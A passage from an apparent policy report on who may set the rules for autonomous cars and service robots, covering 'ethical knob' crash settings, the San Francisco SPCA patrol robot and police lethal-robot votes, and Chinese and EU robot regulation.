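| Passenger's weight *x* | Risk to passenger *p* | Risk to pedestrian *q* | *x* · *p* | (1 − *x*) · *q* | The car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.28 | Goes straight |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 | 0.05 | Goes straight |
| 0.99 | 2% | 100% | 0.0198 | 0.01 | Goes straight |

With an impartial weight of 0.5, the car would swerve in all four cases. In the last row, the passenger values their own life 99 times as highly as the pedestrian's, so the car kills the pedestrian to spare the passenger a 2% risk of death, although swerving would most likely have killed nobody.

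Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept such extreme settings. Their proposal for personal choice therefore still needs a minimum rule, and they leave it to each legal system to limit how selfish a passenger may be. If the knob allowed an illegal setting, both the maker and the passenger would be liable.

### Who is liable for the setting

The knob would also change who is responsible for a death. Contissa and colleagues compare three crashes in which the car must either go straight or swerve. The table shows how they think the law would treat going straight.

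| Going straight kills | Swerving kills | A human driver goes straight | The maker programmed the car to go straight | The car has a knob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians | One passer-by | Justifiable | Doubtful | The setting is irrelevant, and the car should minimise deaths |
| One pedestrian | The passenger | Justifiable by necessity | Depends on the country | Necessity may excuse an egoistic setting |
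| Several pedestrians | The passenger | Justifiable by necessity | Unjustifiable | Necessity may excuse an egoistic setting |

*Necessity* is a legal defence for people who harm somebody to escape a serious danger that they did not cause and could not otherwise avoid. The harm must be proportionate to the danger. It is controversial whether the defence covers the car's maker, who is not in danger. Contissa and colleagues think it may cover a passenger because she is in danger. She might still have to pay compensation, and her insurer would presumably charge more for an egoistic setting.

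They expect that moving responsibility from the maker to the passenger would make the cars easier to bring to market. Lin (2014) had already argued, in *Here's a terrible idea*, that such a transfer only passes the problem on to the customer, and that an injury resulting from the customer's setting may count as premeditated if the customer foresaw it.

Lin's objection seems strong. Contissa and colleagues themselves accept that a passenger who chose the setting in advance, unlike a surprised driver, can't claim that she merely let the car continue on its course. It is hard to see why she should lose that excuse but keep the defense of necessity, since she is in no danger when she sets the knob in her driveway.

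### Why every owner would choose self-protection

In 2017, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued for a mandatory setting, saying that personal settings would make traffic more dangerous for everybody. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides about their paper, gives their example, in which two people are in one car, one person is in another, and only one car can be saved. If the cars follow a rule that minimises harm, one person dies. If each car protects its own passengers and either is equally likely to succeed, an average of 1.5 people die. Somebody who doesn't know which seat they will have therefore has a one in three chance of dying if the cars minimise harm, and a one in two chance if each protects its own passengers.

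Owners would still have a reason to choose the selfish setting. Suppose two owners, Johanna and Karl, will each be a passenger in one unavoidable crash, with the other as the pedestrian. Swerving gives the passenger a 1% risk of death, and going straight gives the pedestrian a 3% risk (both figures are invented). An impartial car swerves, and an egoistic car goes straight. Each cell shows Johanna's total risk first and then Karl's, rounded to the nearest per cent.

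| | Karl chooses impartial | Karl chooses egoistic |
|---|---|---|
| **Johanna chooses impartial** | 1%, 1% | 4%, 0% |
| **Johanna chooses egoistic** | 0%, 4% | 3%, 3% |

If Karl chooses impartial, Johanna can cut her risk from 1% to 0% by choosing egoistic. If he chooses egoistic, she can cut it from 4% to 3% by doing the same. She does better with the egoistic setting either way, and so does Karl. The bottom right cell is the only equilibrium, meaning neither of them can gain by changing their setting alone. But both face a 3% risk there, compared with 1% if both chose impartial. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

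Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, explains that Gogoll and Müller expect even owners who start with a moral setting to switch once they realise that selfish owners are taking advantage of them. Gogoll and Müller propose that the government require one setting, "Minimize the harm for all people affected!", through an industry standard that binds the makers.

The argument works for people who are outside a car about as often as they are in one. Suppose instead that Karl drives almost everywhere and is in the path of somebody else's car only a fifth as often as Johanna. If everyone chooses the egoistic setting, his risk is 0.6%, compared with 1% under the mandatory rule. He gains, while a pedestrian who can't afford a car bears the danger and gets no protection in return. A full case for a mandatory setting therefore has to be based on fairness as well as the owners'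 interests.

Insurance could change the incentives too. Johanna would choose the impartial setting if the egoistic one raised her premium by more than she would pay for a one-point cut in risk. But a rich owner could pay the higher premium, and the pedestrian would be no safer.

### What people said they would buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) found signs of this dilemma in six online surveys of Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Support depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey an average of only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

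Participants were much less keen to own a car that minimised deaths. In the third survey, they imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a scale of 1 to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. In the fourth, people divided 100 points among different kinds of programming. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy for themselves.

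They did not want a law to settle the matter either. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without a government rule requiring such sacrifices and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues worry that a mandatory rule could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays a technology that would avoid many ordinary accidents.

This is a serious objection to Gogoll and Müller's solution, but the surveys are weak evidence that the problem would arise. Participants rated a car they couldn't yet buy, just after imagining it killing them. Real buyers also consider price and comfort, and many would probably never ask how the car handles a crash. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that these attitudes may not last.

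People also seem less selfish when the choice is between risks rather than certain deaths. In a representative survey in Germany, Krügel used interactive pictures of traffic situations and found that participants were willing to accept some risk to benefit other road users. This could change the result of the game. Johanna's impartial setting raises her own risk by one percentage point and lowers Karl's by three, so she would choose it if she cared about his safety more than a third as much as her own.

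### The comparison with medical consent

The best-known argument for personal settings compares them with medical decisions. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar describes a car approaching a narrow mountain tunnel. A child has tripped in front of the entrance, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar thinks there is no single right answer, so any answer designers picked for everybody would be arbitrary.

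Millar argues that when a car must either hit a child or swerve and kill its passenger, the choice is in effect an end-of-life decision for the passenger. Doctors let patients decide whether to have chemotherapy or be resuscitated, and imposing a treatment on them would be paternalism. Likewise, designers who decide for the passenger practise "paternalism by design". A very old passenger might always want to save the child, while others might not want the car to swerve. As in medicine, Millar would require the user's consent only for sufficiently serious choices.

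The comparison supports letting passengers risk their own lives, but not other people's. A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, as does a passenger who chooses to hit the wall, but a passenger who chooses to hit the child is deciding about somebody else's life, which no patient may do. Bracanović makes a similar point about consent. He can presume that a delivery driver agrees to bring him a pizza, but not that the driver agrees to be run over to save him. Buying the car doesn't give its owner authority over other people's lives, just as buying a care robot doesn't give a daughter authority over her mother's drinking.

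This suggests a knob that goes only from impartial to altruistic. It would respect the old passenger's wish to save the child without letting anyone put a stranger's life below their own. But she should be able to use the altruistic setting only when she is alone in the car or the other passengers agree, and a parent shouldn't be able to choose it for a child riding with them.

Supporters of personal settings can reply that a mandatory rule also imposes a contested view. Contissa and colleagues give the example of a car that can either go straight, with a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. Going straight minimises expected deaths, at 0.9 rather than 1.8. But a rule inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, which protects whoever faces the greatest risk, would have the car swerve. Contissa and colleagues find that result counterintuitive,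 though reasonable people could disagree.

However, disagreement about a rule is a poor reason to let each owner decide for everyone else. People also disagree about speed limits, but drivers aren't allowed to set their own.

Bracanović rejects both options and thinks cars should have no rule for choosing one life over another. He cites a German government commission that opposed offsetting lives against each other and warned of a paternalistic state prescribing the correct choice. A car without such a rule could still brake and stay in its lane. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a review of this debate, reports that survey participants preferred this response as a default, whether or not it led to the best outcome. But a car that always stays in its lane also distributes risk, because the person in front of it is in more danger than the person to the side.

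### From rare crashes to everyday driving

Owner choice would still matter if crash dilemmas were extremely rare because, as Krügel argues, cars also distribute risk in ordinary traffic. A car that gives a cyclist more room, for example, may have to drive closer to an oncoming lorry. Critics complain that the debate rests on crashes that hardly ever happen. Bonnefon and colleagues concede that such dilemmas may be extremely rare, and *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* warns that discussing them creates problematic expectations of self-driving cars. This is a good reason not to design a car around the tunnel case.

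Some owners can already influence everyday driving. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, offers five speed profiles from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), they affect how fast the car goes and how often it overtakes and changes lanes. Tesla introduced them in 2025 in place of a maximum speed that owners could set for themselves, and in August 2026 its head of AI indicated that the company had no plans to bring that setting back. (SlashGear dates the removal of a speed cap to July 2026.)

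Owners are responsible for how the car drives but don't have much control over it. A software update can change what a profile does, and some owners complain that "Standard" drives too fast, but the owner still pays the fine. SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* reports that when police in Parker stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone, the driver blamed the system, and the police told him he was still legally responsible. Speeding also endangers people who never chose a profile. A Belgian road-safety group tested the system around Brussels and found that it exceeded the limit in most 30 km/h zones and tried to pass cyclists where this was prohibited (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*).

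The one-way setting would also suit speed. Owners could make the car slower and more cautious, within reason, but could not set it to exceed the speed limit.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) includes a fictional teaching case that sets about the right limit on what a passenger can choose. A passenger who is late for a train selects "fastest route" in a self-driving taxi and keeps telling it to drive faster. The setting changes the route but not the safety margins, so the taxi slows down near a school and the passenger misses the train by three minutes. The passenger fairly complains that the label "fastest" was misleading, but the taxi was right to slow down.

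EU rules already seem to exclude the egoistic setting for fully automated vehicles. The European Commission (2022) set the approval requirements. Comenius Blog's *Top priority* (2024) explains that these vehicles may not put the lives of people inside above those of people outside, or value lives differently by age, gender or disability. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended the requirements, so makers should check the current wording.

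### Service robots with many owners

The collective-action argument applies to service robots wherever several owners share a space. Suppose three companies run delivery robots on the same narrow pavement. A robot that never backs up arrives sooner, as long as the others make way for it. If all three companies set their robots never to back up, robots that meet head-on will block each other and their parcels won't arrive. The companies would probably welcome a city rule on which robot gives way.

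Companies that own robots have less reason than individual owners to welcome a rule that protects pedestrians. An individual owner is sometimes a pedestrian too, but a company loses little when its robots crowd people off the pavement, unless customers or the city object. The city therefore can't rely on companies' self-interest and has to impose the rule for the pedestrians' sake.

A hospital that owns all its robots doesn't have this problem with other owners, but the same problem could arise between its wards. If each ward decides which of its deliveries are urgent, each has a reason to mark them all urgent, and the label soon becomes useless. The hospital can fix this by defining "urgent" for all of them.

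Much of the argument about crashes does not apply to service robots. A sweeper moving at 4 km/h can usually stop in time, so it should hardly ever have to choose which of two people to hit. Most service robots also have no passengers to protect, which removes the best excuse for an egoistic setting. A delivery robot that must either hit a pedestrian or tip into the gutter with its parcel should tip into the gutter, whatever its owner would prefer.

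## Security and police robots in San Francisco

A security robot meant to deter burglars may also deter people who have done nothing wrong, and its owner may not mind. In San Francisco, an animal charity in 2017 and the city's police department in 2022 had to defend their robots in public. The charity sent its robot onto the pavement without a permit, while state law required the police to ask the city's elected politicians first.

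### A patrol robot outside an animal shelter

The San Francisco SPCA (Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals) occupies a whole block in the Mission District. In early November 2017, it began sending a rented K5 robot, made by the Californian company Knightscope, around its car park and the surrounding pavements. The San Francisco Business Times' *Security robot that deterred homeless encampments in the Mission gets rebuke* (2017) describes the K5 as more than five feet tall, weighing 400 pounds (about 180 kilograms) and moving at up to 3 miles an hour. Its four cameras could each read up to 300 number plates a minute, and it could send an alert when somebody on a "blacklist" was nearby.

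The K5 had no weapons. It filmed in every direction while a security guard watched the video from a control room, according to Wired's *The Tricky Ethics of Knightscope's Crime-Fighting Robots* (2017). It said "excuse me" to anybody in its way, and the guard could speak through it in an emergency. If somebody tampered with it, it sounded an alarm and alerted an operations centre (KTVU's *SF SPCA's robot security scaled back after criticism*).

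The charity had good reasons to want more security. Burglars had broken into the building twice, and employees were fed up with harassment and catcalls, officials told The Washington Post (*Crime-fighting robot retired after launching alleged ‘war on the homeless’*, 2017). Jennifer Scarlett, the charity's president, also complained of needles, tents and bicycles on the pavements, and said the robot was easier to walk around than an encampment. The robot cost about $6 an hour to rent, when the city's minimum wage was $14.

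Once the patrols began, the encampments around the campus disappeared and thieves broke into fewer cars. Scarlett herself said it wasn't clear that the robot had caused the decreases, and a month of observations on one block is too little to tell. KTVU found one tent left, across the street, where the robot did not go. People may have moved out of its range, but one tent is weak evidence of that.

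Within about a week of the first patrols, some people setting up camp threw a tarpaulin over the robot, knocked it over and put barbecue sauce on its sensors. Fran Taylor, a local resident, was walking her dog when the robot approached. She shouted at it to stop, and it halted about 10 feet away. She called its route and cameras an attack on people already struggling to survive in an expensive city.

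Jennifer Friedenbach of the Coalition on Homelessness told Wired that people living outdoors feel relief when night comes and fewer eyes are on them, but that a robot was now driving around recording them. Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, said that nobody can expect privacy in a public area. This is a poor answer to Friedenbach, because people who sleep on the pavement have no home to retreat to, so the same camera intrudes much more on their lives than on a passer-by's.

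After the San Francisco Business Times published its story, Scarlett said that the charity had wanted to prevent burglaries and other crimes, "not to disrupt homeless people", and regretted its choice of words. *Security robot terminated after being accused of harassing homeless people* (White, 2017) reports that the charity also ran free clinics twice a month for homeless people's pets. Scarlett's denial may well be sincere, but she had mentioned the camps' disappearance as one of the results. If the robot did drive people away, they lost their place even if she had not intended it.

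### How a pavement permit stopped the patrol

The city had no rule for security robots, but its elected legislature was finishing a law on delivery robots. That law, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 244-17* (2017), applied to motorised devices "used to transport items". A company that wanted to test one had to post notices along the route for 20 days, explain how it would store the robot's pictures, and keep a human operator near the robot, which had to give way to pedestrians. The K5 did not transport items, so none of these requirements applied to it, even though it could read 1,200 number plates a minute.

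City officials relied instead on a general requirement for a permit to operate on the public pavement. On 1 December, the Department of Public Works emailed the charity, telling it to apply for a permit or keep the robot off the pavements. The penalty for carrying on was up to $1,000 a day. Renting the robot for round-the-clock patrols cost $144 a day, so the maximum penalty was nearly seven times the rent. The charity took the robot off the pavements and left Knightscope to talk to the city.

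The permit rule worked quickly, but it did not address people's complaints about whom the robot filmed or drove away. It controlled only whether the robot could use the pavement, so the robot could still patrol the charity's car park.

Publicity led the charity to suspend the rest of the pilot by mid-December. *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry* (Morris, 2017) reports that as the story spread, the charity received hundreds of messages inciting violence and vandalism against it. Officials also reported two acts of vandalism. In a statement quoted by Hoodline (2017), Scarlett called for a "more fully informed, consensus-oriented, local approach" to such devices. In a longer version quoted by Futurism, she included private car parks. Her proposal was sensible, but the charity should have tried this approach before the first patrol.

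Two years later, the city adopted a rule that would have suited the K5 better. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 291-19* (2019) requires a permit to test new kinds of devices on the pavement, including devices that gather data. Applicants must submit a privacy policy and post notices at the site for 20 days while the public comments. The device must carry its operator's contact details and yield to pedestrians. Somebody living in a tent on the route would at least see the notice, but the city's public works director decides whether to hold a hearing.

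The ordinance also created an Office of Emerging Technology to run the scheme. San Francisco Public Works describes the application process on its website and names a contact. But Norman Yee, the supervisor who introduced the law, said in 48 Hills' *What the city can still do to control the rogue robotaxis* that the office never got its staff because the mayor was not interested, "so nothing happened". If he is right, the permit gives people on the pavement much less protection than the ordinance's text suggests.

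### When a polite robot does harm

The K5 seems to have been fairly polite. It moved at walking pace, excused itself, and stopped before it reached Taylor. But even a robot that followed nearly every rule suited to a street sweeper could make a pavement unbearable to sleep on if its owner sent it past the same tents all night.

The harm came from the robot's purpose and route, both of which the owner controlled. The charity got, or at least hoped for, a safer campus, and Knightscope got the rent. The people in the tents were harmed and, like other bystanders, had never agreed to the robot. Taylor could write to the charity, the mayor and the supervisors, and she got a reply from the charity. People without an address or a reliable internet connection would have found that much harder. The charity also had less reason for restraint than the owner of a selfish car, who may sometimes be a pedestrian,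 because its staff were unlikely to end up in a tent outside their office.

Knightscope, the robot's maker, did not restrain the charity and defended its right to protect its property, employees and visitors. That right covers cameras and guards on the charity's own land, but it doesn't let the charity decide who may stay on a public pavement. Li compared his robots to a marked police car parked outside a building, which changes how criminals behave. The comparison supports the critics, because the police have to answer to the public for how they use their cars.

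An owner like this needs a code of conduct and a *use policy*, which is a written statement of what the owner may and may not use its robots for. A code of conduct can require a robot to stop for a person lying on the pavement, but the owner could still send the robot there to make that person leave unless a use policy forbids it.

### California's law on police equipment

Police forces in California already have to write use policies for some of their equipment. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 481* (2021), usually called AB 481, requires three things:

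1. The police department writes a use policy for the equipment and publishes it.
2. The department's governing body approves the policy by passing an ordinance at a regular public meeting, under the State of California's *Government Code*.
3. Every year, the department reports on how it used the equipment, what this cost, what complaints it received and any violations it found.

In San Francisco, the governing body is the elected Board of Supervisors. Elsewhere it can be an appointed board, as a report on the law for the Port of Los Angeles explains. The report also quotes the legislature's findings that decisions about such equipment should be based on meaningful public input, and that police use it more often in low-income Black and Brown communities.

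The law covers equipment that it classes as "military". The California Senate Committee on Public Safety described the bill's purpose as controlling how police acquire surplus federal equipment, but the law's list of military equipment also includes unmanned ground vehicles, which is how police robots came under it. The list refers to remotely piloted vehicles, so a robot like the K5, which patrols by itself, might not be covered even if the police owned one. A charity's robot is not covered, because the law applies only to law enforcement agencies.

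### Two votes in one week

San Francisco's police submitted a policy that would have let them kill with a robot. The robots were remote-controlled, so an officer would have made the decision. The disputed clause allowed lethal force in extreme circumstances involving "risk of loss of life to members of the public" or to officers (quoted in *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Halts Lethal Robot Policy*, Grimes, 2022). *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approve Police Robots For Deadly Force Situations* (Symon, 2022) reports that the robots would have carried explosives. Last-minute amendments limited lethal use to cases where the police had exhausted the alternatives.

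On 29 November 2022, the supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three. Police chief William Scott called lethal robots "a last resort option" for a time of mass violence and saw the vote as a sign of public confidence (San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022)).

The best argument for the policy is that a robot could stop a gunman who is killing people without putting an officer in his line of fire. Patrick Lin, who also objected to letting car buyers choose ethics settings, warned that police who face no risk themselves may use lethal force too often. Stanford CIS's *The Future of Police Robots Began Last Year* quotes him as saying that people do more of something when it has fewer downsides for them.

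Lin's worry is plausible, but it is a general point about incentives, not a finding about police. A robot also weakens one of the clause's grounds for killing, the risk to officers. An officer facing an armed man may have to shoot to save his own life, but one steering a robot from behind a wall can often wait, talk or try something else. The case for lethal force would then depend almost entirely on the danger to other people. A narrower clause could have left out the risk to officers who can safely withdraw.

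The first vote drew protests and national attention. About a hundred people rallied outside City Hall, according to San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD's killer robots are off the table for now*. Supervisor Gordon Mar, who changed sides, said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities (Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022)). Supervisor Dean Preston, one of the three original opponents, argued that the city should be reducing police violence rather than giving officers new tools to kill people (press release, *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*).

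On 6 December, the board explicitly banned deadly force by robot. Fortune (2022) reports that the vote was unanimous. *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate*, by the ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties group that had opposed the policy, says that five supervisors switched sides and the vote was eight to three. The ACLU's numbers are consistent with each other, since three opponents plus the five who switched make eight. The two reports may refer to different motions.

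The ban applied "for now", and the board sent the question back to a committee, so it could still allow lethal robots in limited cases later. Unless the supervisors have voted again since, San Francisco's police may not use robots to kill but may use them for other approved purposes. The department has to publish its policy, so the current wording is public.

### How much public approval is worth

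AB 481 was valuable in San Francisco because it put the plan in writing before the police had used a robot this way under the policy, and it made named politicians vote on it. City law then required a second vote, as the ACLU explains, which gave opponents a week to change the result. Outcry stopped both the charity and the police, but opponents of the police policy had a scheduled vote they could try to influence. Some of the anger at the charity turned into threats and vandalism.

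Still, the procedure nearly failed. The supervisors had discussed the policy for weeks, and eight of them approved it before most of the public noticed. Few residents are likely to read a police department's list of equipment. Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that without the protests and local organising, the policy would have received a "rubber stamping". Requiring public approval may work much worse in a small town where no journalist or campaign group reads the documents.

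Notice can also come too late. Departments that already owned listed equipment had to seek approval by 1 May 2022, according to the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, so the public was commenting on machines that the police had already bought, which are harder to refuse than proposed purchases. The amendments on the day of the first vote made the problem worse, because nobody outside the chamber had time to study them. A better rule would postpone the vote whenever somebody changes a clause on lethal force.

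A board can also quickly lift a ban it has just passed. This board became more cautious because many people were watching, but a later one could permit lethal robots after a mass shooting, when people are frightened. Being able to reverse decisions is partly a strength, since it lets elected politicians correct mistakes. For deadly force, though, a city could make the rule harder to loosen than to tighten, for instance by requiring a larger majority and a longer gap between the two votes.

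A majority can also approve a robot that harms a minority. Many voters might have welcomed the charity's patrols if the supervisors had voted on them, since Business Insider's *Robots are being used to deter homeless people from setting up camp* reported that people praised the robot for cleaning up the streets. Homeless people are a small group with little influence, so a public vote needs limits, such as a rule that no owner may use a robot to clear people off public land.

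### Limits in makers' contracts

Some makers restrict what owners may do with their robots, and these restrictions can apply to private owners whom AB 481 does not cover. When Boston Dynamics began selling its four-legged Spot robot online in 2020, buyers had to agree not to arm it or intentionally use it as a weapon (CBS News' *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot' From Boston Dynamics Now On Sale For $75,000*). The company says its terms also forbid customers to "harm or intimidate any person or animal" (Boston Dynamics' *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities*). Boston Dynamics and five other companies have pledged not to weaponise their robots.

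Boston Dynamics has to enforce its terms itself. Its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) is an agreement between the company and the customer, so a bystander would normally have no right to enforce it. A limit is easiest to enforce before the sale, because afterwards the company may never learn what the robot is doing. Boston Dynamics turned down somebody who wanted Spot for a haunted house, an executive told the Associated Press in an interview carried by NDTV. Refusing a large police force would cost the company much more than losing one haunted house.

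A lease gives the maker more leverage than a sale, because the maker can ask for the robot back. But the maker writes the terms and can change them without a public vote. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (December 2025) is already version 1.16.

A ban on weapons is fairly easy to apply, since most people would agree on whether a robot is carrying a bomb, but a ban on intimidation is much harder. If the K5 had come with one, the charity could have said the robot was deterring thieves, and people in the tents could have said it was frightening them. Knightscope would have had to choose between them while the charity was paying to rent the robot. It sided with the charity in the actual dispute, and there is little reason to think a ban would have changed that.

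Contract limits are a useful extra barrier against armed robots, but a police force can still buy one from a company that hasn't made the pledge. A city that wants a limit should put it in its own law or purchase contract, where public officials can enforce it.

### Writing a use policy

WORLD's *Policing robots make the rounds* reports that security robots now patrol blocks of flats and that American police are trying out other new machines. A landlord using a robot on private land usually doesn't need a pavement permit, which the city could refuse, and AB 481 doesn't apply. Tenants meet the robot every day at their front door, but they may have no more say over it than the people outside the animal shelter had.

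Owners like these could start with a short use policy. Here is a proposal for the charity and the police:

| | Charity's patrol robot | Police robot |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Watch the charity's building and car park | Inspect suspected bombs and places too dangerous for officers |
| Forbidden uses | Moving people off public land, or following somebody who has done nothing wrong | Deadly force, and routine patrols |
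| Pictures | Delete them after a few days unless there has been a crime | Keep them only as evidence or to review what the police did |
| Who must agree to a new use | The city, if the robot is to leave the charity's land | The supervisors, in two public votes |
| Who handles complaints | A named person at the charity, then the city | Somebody outside the police |

The two policies differ because the owners have different jobs and powers. A landlord could adapt the charity's version by letting tenants vote on new uses. The ban on moving people off public land should apply to every private owner, and the city should enforce it, since the charity could have deleted the rule from its own policy.

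The row on new uses needs the most attention, because an owner can change a robot's purpose without buying a new machine. With different software, a street sweeper like those in Nanjing could report where people were sleeping, and it would look the same to passers-by.

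## Chinese and European rules that owners may not change

The animal charity in San Francisco could have removed any rule from its own use policy, but owners cannot remove rules set by law. China and the European Union (EU) have existing or planned laws that could supply some of the minimum rules proposed for hospitals, streets and homes. Most of these place duties on the robot's maker, so they bind the owner mainly by limiting what the owner can change on the robot.

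### China's guidelines for robot developers

On 30 November 2026, China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reports that under the guidelines, a robot must carry an easily recognisable sign that it is a robot and must not imitate a human in a way that could mislead people. People must also be able to stop it and take over.

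Developers of robots for children, older people and disabled people have extra duties to assess the particular risks to these groups and to design the robot to prevent excessive dependence and emotional manipulation. If a robot offers long-term companionship, they must also assess how hard it would be for a user to give it up, and provide a way to end the relationship. They may not optimise a robot to make people use it for longer or become more attached to it. This rule matters most where a company earns more when lonely customers talk to the robot for longer.

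The guidelines also take account of the setting. The Chinese technology news site ITHome reports in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则* that developers must reassess the risks after a major update, an added function, an increase in autonomy or a change in where the robot works. A company that adapted a hotel delivery robot for a dementia ward would have to consider the patients there before going ahead. This seems a good way to handle different settings, because nobody has to write separate norms for each one in advance.

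However, the guidelines are for developers, and N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026), a Bosnian news report, points out that they are not a binding product standard. A care home that buys a finished robot and moves it to another ward isn't developing anything, so the duty to reassess the risks doesn't clearly apply to it.

### A plan for mandatory humanoid standards

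On 2 December, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a plan for nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, including one on ethics. The ministry asked for comments until 9 December on whether to start drafting them. N1 reports that each standard then has an 18-month drafting period. A finished text is therefore unlikely before the middle of 2028.

Xinhua, the state news agency, lists what the ethics standard would cover:

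- The robot would have to keep signalling that it is a robot.
- The user would have to confirm any intimate physical contact.
- The user could switch off the robot's emotional mode with one touch.
- The robot would have to limit "excessive" emotional companionship and could not induce emotional dependence.
- It would have to protect people automatically in private situations, encrypt biometric data such as face scans, and delete data within set time limits.
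- Each robot would have a unique code that nobody could alter.

Reports differ on how a robot would have to disclose that it is a robot. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) also describes a signal that lasts as long as the robot is on, while Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) describes an announcement at every start and periodic reminders. The difference matters in dementia care, where a permanent label or light would bother hardly anyone, but a robot that kept repeating "I am a robot" could distress somebody who keeps forgetting it. The caregivers interviewed by Akinrintoyo and Salomons sometimes left a mistake uncorrected to avoid such distress. The drafters could require disclosure but let the user choose the form.

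"Excessive" companionship will be much harder to define. A widow might talk to her robot for three hours a day because she enjoys it or because nobody visits her, and an inspector couldn't tell which from the number of hours. The one-touch switch seems a better rule because it leaves the decision to her and is easy to test. In a care home, though, the drafters would have to specify whether the resident or the nurse controls the switch.

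N1 names the China Electronics Standardization Institute, Peking University and the robot makers UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot as the main drafters. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) also mentions public bodies, universities and manufacturers. The makers know what is technically feasible, but they have a commercial interest in the companionship that the standard would limit. Neither report names an organisation of patients, carers or care homes. The ministry should involve such organisations during the 18 months, because a one-week comment period on whether to begin is not enough.

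Many robots will reach their owners before the standard takes effect. Global Times reports that China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expected to make more than 100,000 over the full year. The standard would also not cover box-shaped delivery robots or robotic street sweepers, because they aren't humanoids.

A separate draft from 6 November would give robots of every type an identity code. ITHome reports that the code would identify the maker, the product and the individual machine, with a further part for other information. By May, makers had put codes on more than 28,000 humanoids under an earlier scheme. Such codes are a step towards the register that Boden and colleagues compared with the one for cars. But a pedestrian knocked over by a sweeper also needs the owner's name, so somebody would have to keep an up-to-date record of who owns the robot with each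 code.

### Europe's abandoned licence for users

In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission for new laws on robotics, and attached two model licences, one for designers and one for users. The user licence would have required users to respect people's physical and psychological frailty and to turn off video monitors during intimate procedures. It would have barred them from collecting personal information without explicit consent or modifying a robot to work as a weapon.

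Most of these duties would fall on what this report calls the owner. The rule on intimate procedures would have suited home care well, but the rule on consent would have kept most robots with cameras off the streets, because a street-sweeping robot can't ask every passer-by for consent. The licence was a short list of conditions and, unlike a driving licence, required no exam.

The Commission never turned it into law. The resolution also called for compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Van der Schoor and colleagues say the EU recommends both. The EU has since concentrated on regulating products and the companies that sell them, though it also places some duties on the organisations that use them.

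### When a change makes the owner a manufacturer

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, covers most working robots, including delivery robots and sweepers. Van der Schoor and colleagues explain that it recognises autonomous mobile machinery as a separate category. Makers must assess the hazards to people who work with the robot and to people who only share a space with it.

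One of its requirements is very close to a minimum rule. The maker sets the limits of the robot's safety functions in the risk assessment, and the control system must not let an operator change settings in a way that could create a hazard. The same applies to changes the robot makes while learning.

An owner who alters the robot anyway may become its manufacturer in the eyes of the law. This happens if the change is a *substantial modification*, which has to meet four conditions:

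1. Somebody changes the machine, physically or through software, after it has gone on sale or into use.
2. The maker did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. The new danger calls for guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

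The owner must then do what the maker originally did, including assessing the risks, preparing technical documentation and declaring that the machine meets the requirements. This would deter most hospitals, which have neither the staff nor the documents for it.

The fourth condition narrows the rule. The dairy farmers who removed their robots' warning buzzers clearly met the first condition, and probably the second and third. They met the fourth if the missing warning calls for a new protective device, but not if putting the buzzer back is enough. In that case the farmers do not become manufacturers, though workplace safety laws may still require them to protect their employees.

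The regulation also requires makers to design autonomous machines whose behaviour can evolve so that they respond to people appropriately, for instance in words or gestures, and tell their operators what they are going to do. The word "appropriately" is vague. Van der Schoor and colleagues have a similar complaint about human oversight, which the regulation requires without making clear when and how it should take place. This is a problem for a guide robot in a city centre, where no technician is nearby.

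### The AI Act and its new dates

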